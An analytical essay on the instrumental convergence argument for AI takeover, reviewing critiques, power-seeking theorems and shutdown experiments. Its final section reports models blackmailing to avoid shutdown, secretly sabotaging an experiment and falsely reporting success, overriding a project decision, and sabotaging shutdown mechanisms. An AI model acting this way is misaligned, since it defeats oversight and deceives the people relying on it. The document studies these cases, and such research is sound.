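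This reply works, but it makes the second link of the argument depend on the first. Power is useful to both decent and ruthless agents, but only a ruthless one will disempower humanity to get it. Instrumental convergence therefore shows why a system with little regard for people would be dangerous even if its final goal sounded harmless, but it can't show by itself that a system is dangerous.

Thorstad's strongest claim is broader than some versions of the argument require. Carlsmith's version requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power on a catastrophic scale, not that a wide range of intelligent agents do. The broader claim matters most to people who want to predict trouble without knowing anything about a system's values. Anyone with direct evidence that a particular system cares very little about people doesn't need it.

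### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Sharadin objects to an earlier step, the claim that extreme resources are useful for almost any goal. In his reconstruction, Bostrom's first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Bostrom concludes that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise but argues that no existing account of what "promotes" means supports the second.

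Bostrom's wording suggests that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This definition needs a baseline, and one option is the chance of success if the agent did nothing. Sharadin gives the example of Artie, an academic who has applied for a job and will get it only by leaving the hiring committee alone. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote Artie's goal, but it doesn't count as promoting it under this definition, because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself.

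Another answer is "more likely than if the agent didn't take this action". Suppose writing to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and Artie would write to the dean if not to the head of department. By this measure, writing to the head of department doesn't make success more likely, even though it guarantees success.

A third possibility is to compare the probability of success just after the action with the probability just before it. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that Artie will publish regularly, which gives a 95% chance of tenure. There is a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, which gives a 75% chance, and a 2% chance of never publishing, which gives a 0.1% chance. Before Artie decides, the overall probability of tenure is:

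0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If Artie decides to publish sporadically, his probability of getting tenure falls from 91.1% to 75%. On this account, publishing sporadically works against getting tenure, which is absurd because he is much more likely to get tenure if he publishes sporadically than if he never publishes.

Sharadin's solution is to say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative:

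Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if P(goal, given X) > P(goal, given Y)

Whether publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure depends on the alternative. It does compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Specifying the alternative deals with all three problems, but it also means that the claim "acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal" is incomplete until we know what the agent would do instead.

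Suppose a system wants to calculate a quadrillion digits of pi by the end of the year. It has a 5% chance of succeeding with its current computers, a 90% chance if it rents some more, and a 60% chance if it tries to seize every computer on Earth, because people would fight back. Seizing the computers promotes its goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with renting. Sharadin concludes that probability-based accounts of what it means to promote a goal undermine Bostrom's argument, and that the main rival accounts, which are based on how well an action fits a goal, do no better.

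The objection works well against the blanket claim that extreme resources help with almost any goal. It is less effective against the idea behind that claim, because a capable planner can compare its options and choose the one that best serves its goal without a theory of what it means to "promote" a goal. Defenders can therefore drop that word and restate the thesis as the claim that, for many goals, the best available plan involves gaining a great deal of power.

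The restated thesis also covers goals that Sharadin's formula does not fit well. A system whose goal is to compute *as many digits as possible* does not simply succeed or fail, so it would compare the expected number of digits. Suppose that renting computers gives a 90% chance of one quadrillion digits, that seizing all the world's computers gives a 60% chance of a million quadrillion, and that a failed plan yields nothing. Renting then yields 0.9 quadrillion digits on average, and seizing yields 600,000 quadrillion. This system would seize the computers, whereas one that needed only a quadrillion digits would rent, because renting is more likely to succeed.

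Defenders who accept this version have to give up some generality. They need to specify what kind of goal the system has, what its options are, including the peaceful ones, and how much better the power-seeking plan is. Sharadin notes that even if nearly every agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources, that reason may be so weak that other considerations easily outweigh it.

### The timing problem

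The claim that agents will protect their goals faces a separate objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and the next morning she leaves the wall half finished.

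If instrumental rationality only requires people to take the means to the goals they have, Marian never seems to have broken the rule. She worked towards the goal on the first day, when she had it, and didn't on the second, when she no longer had it.

Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. In Thorstad's terms, they accept Goal Realization but deny that, for a rational agent, Goal Pursuit follows from it. They argue only that an AI system that dropped its goals would not be making a mistake, not that AI systems will drop them.

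The obvious response is that Marian went wrong on the first day, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would never get one without pressing the button, yet didn't press it. The paper anticipates this and argues that abandoning a goal can't make someone fail at it while they still have it, because the failure comes later, when they no longer have the goal. But the mistake seems to come earlier. It is irrational to neglect a necessary step towards something you want, and Marian did that on the first day, whatever happened afterwards.

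There is still something right in the paper's argument, which a little notation makes clearer. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the state of the world on each future day. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, and V₁, V₂ and so on be the values it will have on those days. An agent could try to maximise the expected total of either of these:

- V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …
- V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that uses the top formula judges the whole future by the values it has now. Suppose it wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and someone offers to replace that goal with counting to ten. It will refuse, because the change would lead to fewer digits. An agent that uses the bottom formula judges each day by the values it will have that day. It has no reason to protect its present goal, and might welcome a replacement that is trivially easy to satisfy.

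Both agents can be consistent, so we can't tell from rationality alone which one a developer will produce. The paper is right about that much, but an agent that uses the top formula wouldn't be unusual. Most parents who want their children to be safe would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, even if they would feel no regret after taking it. If AI systems care about the future in this way, they have a reason to protect their goals.

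Developers have some reason to build systems with persistent goals, since an assistant that forgot its goal every night would be of little use on a long project. But a system can pursue a goal persistently without resisting correction, just as a good builder can work on the same house for months and still stop when the client cancels the job.

### Is the thesis too vague?

In October 2026, Arepo's *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* made a broader attack. Arepo says that instrumental convergence is a sweeping prediction people made before they had any evidence, and that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also argues that the term has been defined so unclearly that it may not have predicted anything about the real world. On the best interpretation Arepo can find, it did much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should. Yet people in AI safety still seem to rely on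 it, often without saying so, when they estimate how likely an AI takeover is.

The complaint about vagueness has some force. Omohundro's drives are supposed to appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A defender can therefore count it as a success when a system resists being switched off, and say that training counteracted the drive when a system doesn't resist. Because the theory can explain both results so easily, neither gives it much support.

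Thorstad's three claims are still clear enough to be true or false, and Goal Realization is plainly true in many cases. A working computer, for example, is more useful than a broken one both for calculating pi and for modelling a reef. Researchers could test Goal Pursuit by giving one model a hundred unrelated tasks, threatening to interrupt each one, and counting how often the model interferes with the interruption. If the thesis is right, the model should interfere across many tasks, and more often when an interruption would stop it from finishing. If it interferes only in stories about rebellious robots, imitation would be a better explanation.

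Yudkowsky's superconducting machine suggests another limit of the thesis. The explorers can infer that an intelligent builder made the machine because they have already found it. Predicting what an AI system will do requires reasoning in the other direction, from the system to its behavior. This depends on how strongly the system pursues its goals, what else it values and what it can do. The thesis doesn't provide this information, so people who use it to forecast takeover must get it elsewhere.

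Arepo wants a framework based more on evidence, and worries that fear of takeover may do harm by encouraging nationalism and warlike attitudes. Armchair predictions have a poor record, which is a good reason to give more weight to how AI systems behave, but not much of a reason to ignore a specific mechanism that people can check, especially for systems more capable than any yet observed.

### Which goals make power useful

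The thesis that survives these objections is narrower and depends on the kind of goal a system has. Comparing the pi system with one that has a small, short-term goal shows the difference most clearly.

| Subgoal | Calculate as many digits of pi as possible | Book a restaurant table for tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Useful indefinitely, unless a successor will do the work | Useful until the restaurant confirms |
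| Keeping the same goal | Useful indefinitely, if the system judges the future by its present values | Useful for a few minutes |
| Self-improvement and better technology | Useful whenever the gains repay the effort | Rarely worth the time |
| Resources and power | More will nearly always produce more digits | A telephone is usually enough |

An open-ended goal, which can always be achieved to a greater degree, gives a system the strongest reason to acquire resources, because the system never has enough. A long-term goal gives the strongest reason to survive and to keep the same values, because more of what the system is trying to achieve lies in the future. The pi system's goal is both open-ended and long-term.

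The reef system falls somewhere in between. It needs a limited number of ships and laboratories, so it has no use for unlimited matter. But it has to guard against threats for centuries, and people are one of those threats. So even a limited goal can make power useful if achieving it requires keeping others from interfering for a very long time.

Even the restaurant booking could be unsafe under some assumptions. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a system with a limited target can never be completely certain it has met that target. If the system has no other goals, it might keep gathering resources to check its work, raising its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%. A system that gives some weight to the resources it uses, or that stops once it is confident enough, has no reason to do this. Developers therefore have to limit both the task and how far the system will go to be sure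 of completing it.

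## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Claiming that power is useful for "most" goals requires a way to count goals. Several researchers have tried to provide one with mathematical models, in which they can prove how an agent would behave under many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known result, using a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning.

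### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, and that action takes it from its current state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward every time it is in that state.

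A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total when later rewards count for less:

total = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the next one, R gives the reward, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it arrives one step later and as 8.1 two steps later. An agent with γ close to 1 discounts later rewards very little, so its choices depend mainly on where it ends up.

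Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small environment. The agent starts in a hallway and has three options:

- It can shut down, which takes it to a state called Off, where it stays forever.
- It can enter the left room, which has two places, L1 and L2. It can stay at L1 as long as it likes, but after each visit to L2 it has to go back to L1.
- It can enter the right room, which also has two places, R1 and R2. It can stay at either.

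Once the agent has entered a room, it can't return to the hallway.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Goals in this model are reward functions, so the power of a state depends on how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could earn starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The fraction at the front converts a total over the whole future into an amount per step. Without it, power would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

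Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent at Off can only collect the same reward again and again, which is 0.5 on average, so Off has a power of 0.5. An agent at R1 can settle in whichever of two places has the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so R1 has a power of 2/3. L1's power falls in between, at about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only half the time.

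The results depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded Off and nothing else, Off would have the most power. To avoid choosing a favoured set, the paper takes any list of rewards and considers every way of assigning them to the states, called a permutation.

### Counting the permutations

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to Off, L1, L2, R1 and R2, one each. Suppose the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, which makes the hallway's reward irrelevant. The best choice then depends mostly on where the 5 goes.

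| Place with the 5 | Permutations | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 24 | Shut down |
| L1 | 24 | Go left |
| R1 or R2 | 48 | Go right |
| L2 | 24 | Depends on the other rewards |

If L2 has the 5, an agent in the left room can alternate between L2 and L1, which earns the average of 5 and L1's reward. In 6 permutations, L1 has the 4, so the average is 4.5 and going left is best. In another 6, L1 has the 3, so the average is 4, which ties with whichever other place has the 4. In the remaining 12, L1 has only 1 or 2, so the agent does best by going to the place with the 4, which is Off in 4 permutations and in the right room in 8.

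Shutting down is therefore the single best choice in 28 of the 120 permutations, going left in 30, and going right in 56; the other 6 are ties. Spacing the rewards differently changes these totals slightly, but shutting down is never the single best choice in more than 30.

Turner and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. One is that states with more options tend to have more power. If the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of all the possible futures from another, then the first state has more power than the second in at least as many permutations as it has less. The other is that preserving options tends to be optimal. If one action leads to a region that includes a relabelled copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can reach each region only through the action that leads to it, then the first action is optimal in at least as many permutations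 as the second.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If going left beats going right under some permutation, then exchanging the rewards of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, makes going right better, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left, and can also stay in either place. The swap pairs each permutation that favours the left room with one that favours the right, so going left can't be better under more permutations than going right.

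These two results hold for any discount rate, but they require an exact match between regions, which few realistic environments have. Another result is easier to apply and concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state if they could settle in several others. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can settle into thousands of patterns of movement. Most permutations of the rewards therefore make it best to stay alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

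However, the optimal action does not always give the most power. The paper gives an example with three possible end states. A longer route keeps all three available, while a more direct route leads to only two of them. The longer route gives more power, but it is optimal only when the third end state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time if rewards are random.

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources in ways that leave others with less, but their model has only one agent, so it can't be used to determine when one agent's gain in power reduces another's.

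### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that these results are about the wrong claim. The argument for catastrophe requires the strongest of his three versions of convergence, that many systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The results instead show that many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. That would explain why a system that already wanted to take over would resist being shut down, but not why it wanted to take over.

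Defenders could argue that a system that wants to keep its options open will take resources from people. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people might remove options too, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. And even a system that likes having options may not like them enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wiping out all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

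The paper's use of the word "power" can also mislead. It means the ability to achieve a range of goals, so a system whose goal is to save the whales would seek power too.

Thorstad challenges this way of counting with his Dreamland example. Suppose engineers replace Off with Dreamland, a network of 16 connected places that the agent can never leave. The agent can move freely between these places or stay in any of them, but all it does there is count sheep. With the four places in the two rooms, there are now 20 places to put the rewards. The highest reward lands in Dreamland in 16/20, or 80%, of permutations, and in those cases entering Dreamland is the best choice. If this counting shows that most agents would avoid shutdown, it also shows that most would choose to count sheep forever.

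If defenders accept this conclusion, engineers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If they reject it, the natural reason is that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, so it would treat Dreamland much like Off. But then we can't judge how attractive a region is by counting its states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on doing so.

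The second answer seems right. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has no reason to prefer one part of Dreamland to another, and would avoid all of it for the same reason it avoids being switched off. This is a good reason to expect that particular system to resist shutdown, but it comes from the system's goal, and counting permutations does not strengthen it.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, so permutations of those values don't affect what it does. An agent that values Off at 3, each place in the left room at 2, and each place in the right room at 1 will shut down. Under most permutations of those numbers it would have done something else, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

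He compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values those outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four outcomes rank helping highest, so three quarters of them favour a crime. It would be absurd to conclude that he was lucky not to be a criminal, because the values he got from his upbringing were not assigned at random.

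The comparison is fair if training shapes a system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's. The permutations matter more where training leaves the values open, such as when a system has learned what to do in ordinary office work but has no settled view about a situation unlike anything in its training.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem is about optimal policies, which no real system has. Before Turner changed his mind, a critic told him that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated and need infinite computing power. The critic compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can give the same answers as real skill in simple cases but is completely different from it. One can also say useful things about a system without knowing the optimal policy. For example, the critic knew almost nothing about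 perfect play in the video game StarCraft, but was still sure that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

Turner replied that studying optimal agents was a sensible, simplifying first step. He argued that if most goals are better served by staying switched on, a reasonably intelligent system could notice that without being perfect. He later added a note saying that the critic had been "very right", that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that ignoring the point had made his work much less influential. He also came to reject the idea that a reward function specifies an AI system's goal. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the system during training, and the system may never represent it as a goal.

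Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about a system that plans using its own goals. This change of view doesn't affect the mathematics, but anyone applying it to a trained network now has to show that the network contains such goals and find out what they are.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, had already extended the result beyond optimal agents. They call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. They show that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, and that many decision procedures have it, including some that learn from experience and are far from optimal. They explicitly speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most reward functions would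 therefore produce a power-seeker. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this goes well beyond what they proved. Developers also choose their reward functions, so the effects of the ones they choose matter more than the effects of most possible ones.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the agent that learned to run right because the coin was always on the right, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent ends up with one of these goals at random.

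The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training places no limits on how its goal values them. Suppose that by carrying on, the agent could reach any one of n different states and keep returning to it. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those n states, because the agent could collect their rewards repeatedly. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of them gives a new goal that makes carrying on better. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the swap affects only states not seen in training.

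Each goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to n different goals that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

This partly answers Thorstad's objection about permutations, because it considers only the values that training could have produced. But the result depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, be patient, and be in a world with a finite number of states and no negative rewards. The two most doubtful assumptions are that every goal compatible with training is equally likely and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it met in training.

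Real training makes some compatible goals more likely than others. A network that has learned to comply with a thousand shutdown requests will probably comply with the next one, even if the details are new. In the model, however, the new shutdown state has no connection to earlier ones, so we can't use the agent's past compliance to predict what it will do. The theorem therefore shows how much could go wrong if learning didn't generalise at all. To estimate the risk from a real system, researchers have to measure how well its training on shutdown carries over to new situations.

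### A theorem about resources

An earlier result, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, deals with resources directly. In their model, as Thorstad describes it, the universe consists of separate regions. An agent scores each region separately, tries to maximise the total, and can move resources between regions. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns everything the agent invests in a region, and sometimes more.

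Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region and can get more resources out of it than it uses to extract them. If it could use the surplus to do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes something from the region. Caring about the region isn't always enough to protect it. The agent will still take resources if they would produce more value elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing the region.

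Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Destroying a working bit releases one unit of energy, and the agent can spend one unit to restore a used bit elsewhere. Suppose it values each working bit at 1 in the region where humans live and at 3 everywhere else. Destroying a bit in the human region loses it 1 but lets it restore a bit worth 3, so it keeps destroying bits there as long as there are used bits to restore elsewhere.

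Thorstad points out, however, that the result depends entirely on the weights, which come from outside the model. If the human region had the weight of 3, the agent would bring resources into it. Engineers might also cap how much value the agent can get from any one region, or have it discount plans that people would probably consider catastrophic. The theorem shows what follows if a system gives people too little weight, so it isn't a reason to expect that a system will do so.

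### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's list in a more general way. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. Since we know nothing about these desires, he treats them as a random draw. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value for Sia, that a world's actual value is as likely to be above that expected value as below it, and that knowing how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others. He then asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than if it chose at random.

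If Sia has only two options in a one-off decision, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the options are, so there is no bias. With three or more options, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a single known world, while another leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. The second action's expected value is an average of four random numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. The first action's value depends on only one random number, so it varies twice as much and is more likely to be either the best or the worst option available. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

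Sia also tends to keep its desires. In one example, Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would determine which one it picks. If it changes them, it gets one known world. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two other worlds it likes better. When the values Sia assigns to the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two thirds of the time. This calculation assumes that Sia judges the future by its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality alone doesn't require this.

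Finally, Sia tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others on later days. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will usually wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. If Sia made itself more intelligent, it might even leave more to chance, since it can't predict what it would choose afterwards. He also shows that preferring options that leave more choices open is different from wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. A version of Sia that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, because far more of the possible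 plans begin with playing.

A reader objected that Gallow's draft compared the wrong things. The reader's example was an agent that has a million turns to make small changes to the world and can use the first to improve its technology, which would make every later change ten times as large. Gallow's result implies that Sia is as likely to prefer any one complete plan as any other, but the reader's question was whether its favourite plan probably begins with improving technology. Gallow replied that more plans might begin that way, but that those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader then suggested keeping the number of actions the same and removing chance altogether, and still expected the agent to improve its technology first.

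Drawing Sia's desires at random is also questionable. Under a random draw, knowing that Sia likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict whether it would like a world with a million and one. Almost any goal that developers would recognise, good or bad, values similar worlds similarly. Such goals often make resources useful, because more of the same input brings more of the same result. The lack of a bias towards resources may therefore come partly from including a vast number of desires that no training process would produce.

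Even so, it is hard to avoid the main conclusion of *Instrumental Divergence*, the published version of Gallow's paper: the biases he found give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Someone who knows nothing about a system's goals can predict very little about its behaviour.

### When options differ in power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He points out that the earlier theorems make detailed assumptions about the agent's rewards or environment, and looks for something more general. His model is a decision tree in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and every path ends in an outcome. At any point, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. An agent has more power when it has more lotteries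 to choose from.

Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its utilities. No outcome is more likely than any other to have a high value, nothing is ruled out in advance, and the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He then defines three grades of convergence. A ranking of situations is:

- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one;
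- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

Whether power is convergent depends on what it means for one set of lotteries to be larger than another. Tarsney considers four answers.

| A situation gives more power if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
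| It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers a relabelled copy of every lottery the other does, and more | Weak |
| It extends a relabelled copy of the other's range in every direction | Strict |

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With its present computers, a system can give any one of them a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more computers, it could raise that to 70%, leaving 15% for each of the others. It could then raise or lower the chance of any outcome further than before, so any system that prefers some outcomes to others will prefer to have the extra computers. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it will accept up to about a 29% chance of ending up with nothing to get them, because the remaining 71% chance is worth 0.71 × 0.7, or about the 0.5 it can expect without them.

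Tarsney's approach supports some of the subgoals that Gallow's does not. A system that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If a system could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as many options, and usually more. Information also leaves it with at least as many options, because it can always ignore what it learns.

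Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival mainly because they assume different things about what a system can care about. Tarsney assumes that surviving and doing nothing could lead to the same outcome as being destroyed. Gallow treats those as different worlds, and Sia might prefer either one. Tarsney's assumption fits a system that cares only about results, such as how many digits of pi have been computed. Gallow's also allows for systems that care about how results come about, including ones that dislike taking power.

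But unlike in the example with the extra computers, most real options open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be convergent in the way he wants. We can't correctly order some pairs of situations without knowing more about the agent.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and a system can choose between two kinds of control. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%.

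A system that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. It would choose the veto, which guarantees it a value of 1, whereas the boost leaves a 1/12 chance of the bad outcome. A system that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It would choose the boost, which gives it a 25% chance of getting what it wants, compared with 11% under the veto. Neither option gives more power in general, so knowing that systems tend to seek power doesn't tell us which one a system will choose.

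### Near-absolute power

The difficulty largely disappears as a system approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can be better for a system that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, because both the easily pleased system and the demanding one could be sure of getting their best outcome. Nobody could have that much control, but coming very close to it would be almost as good.

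How much a system would risk for absolute power still depends on its alternatives. If the demanding system has only the boost, it should accept up to a 75% chance of ending up with nothing in exchange for a chance at absolute power. If the easily pleased system has the veto, it can already guarantee itself a value of 1, so it has nothing to gain by taking a risk.

Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. A system with badly wrong goals would be in this kind of conflict with people, so it could be sure of achieving those goals only if people couldn't stop it.

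This connects the second link of the argument to the fourth. A decisive strategic advantage would bring a system close to absolute power, so convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of systems that have a real chance of gaining one. In a world of many competing powers, even the strongest systems would face rivals, and seeking power would be risky and would close off other things they might want. Tarsney thinks convergence might then be of relatively little use in predicting what they would do.

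So someone who doubts that any system could get that far ahead has a reason to be less confident about the second link too. Tarsney's result most strongly supports Bostrom's scenario of a single dominant system, and gives much less support to Carlsmith's, in which power is spread across many systems. To judge how likely Carlsmith's scenario is, we need evidence of how AI systems behave when they can gain a small amount of power.

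## What AI systems have done so far

In 2025, researchers placed language models in invented situations where a model could keep running, or finish its work, only by doing something its operators would object to. In 2026, models did such things to real computer systems during tests meant to measure something else. Both kinds of behaviour are relevant to the claim Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, that AI systems will seek survival, resources and power because these help them achieve their goals.

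### Blackmail in a fictional company

In its "Agentic Misalignment" study, Anthropic gave models jobs in a simulated company where they could read internal emails. In one test, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and revealing that an executive was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, it turned to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. This was most likely when the model faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

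This looks a lot like Omohundro's chess robot. It also looks like a thriller, since the model learns of a threat and finds a secret it can use in the same batch of emails. Language models have read plenty of fiction about machines that fight to survive, so Claude may have been continuing a familiar story. Anthropic now favours a similar explanation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it.

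The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model copied a character, developers can fix the problem by teaching it a better one, and there is no particular reason for it to return as models become more capable. If the model worked out that it needed to survive to achieve its goal, models that plan better should reach the same conclusion more often. Anthropic's success in removing the behaviour is some evidence for imitation, although the model could instead have learned that blackmail is the wrong answer in this kind of test.

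In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company, on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The files show that the agent has already objected, because the change would leave the other model unable to say that it withdraws its consent, and that the project leader has overruled the objection.

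Twelve models each went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it secretly made sure the training would have no effect, reported success, and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, but told the team each time.

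These rates don't measure how often models would do this at work. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

The results are bad news for anyone who wants models to accept human decisions, but they are weak evidence for instrumental convergence because the agents weren't trying to survive or gain resources. They seem to have acted out of concern for another model's welfare. Researchers at the University of California found similar behavior, which they call "peer preservation", in models that acted to protect other models from shutdown. They suggested that the models may have picked up a human instinct to protect others, or a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). If so, protecting other models is closer to a final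 goal than to a subgoal, and belongs with the first link of the argument.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

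Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find out why. In this version of the experiment, the model had to collect the problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would prevent it from finishing. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each set 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instructions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
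|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. When Gemini had received a warning and still didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time.

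Google DeepMind concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that this explains their behaviour better than a survival drive does. Its researchers see a risk of accidents but little evidence that the models have goals of their own. They also found that in a third of the runs where Gemini had no warning and failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

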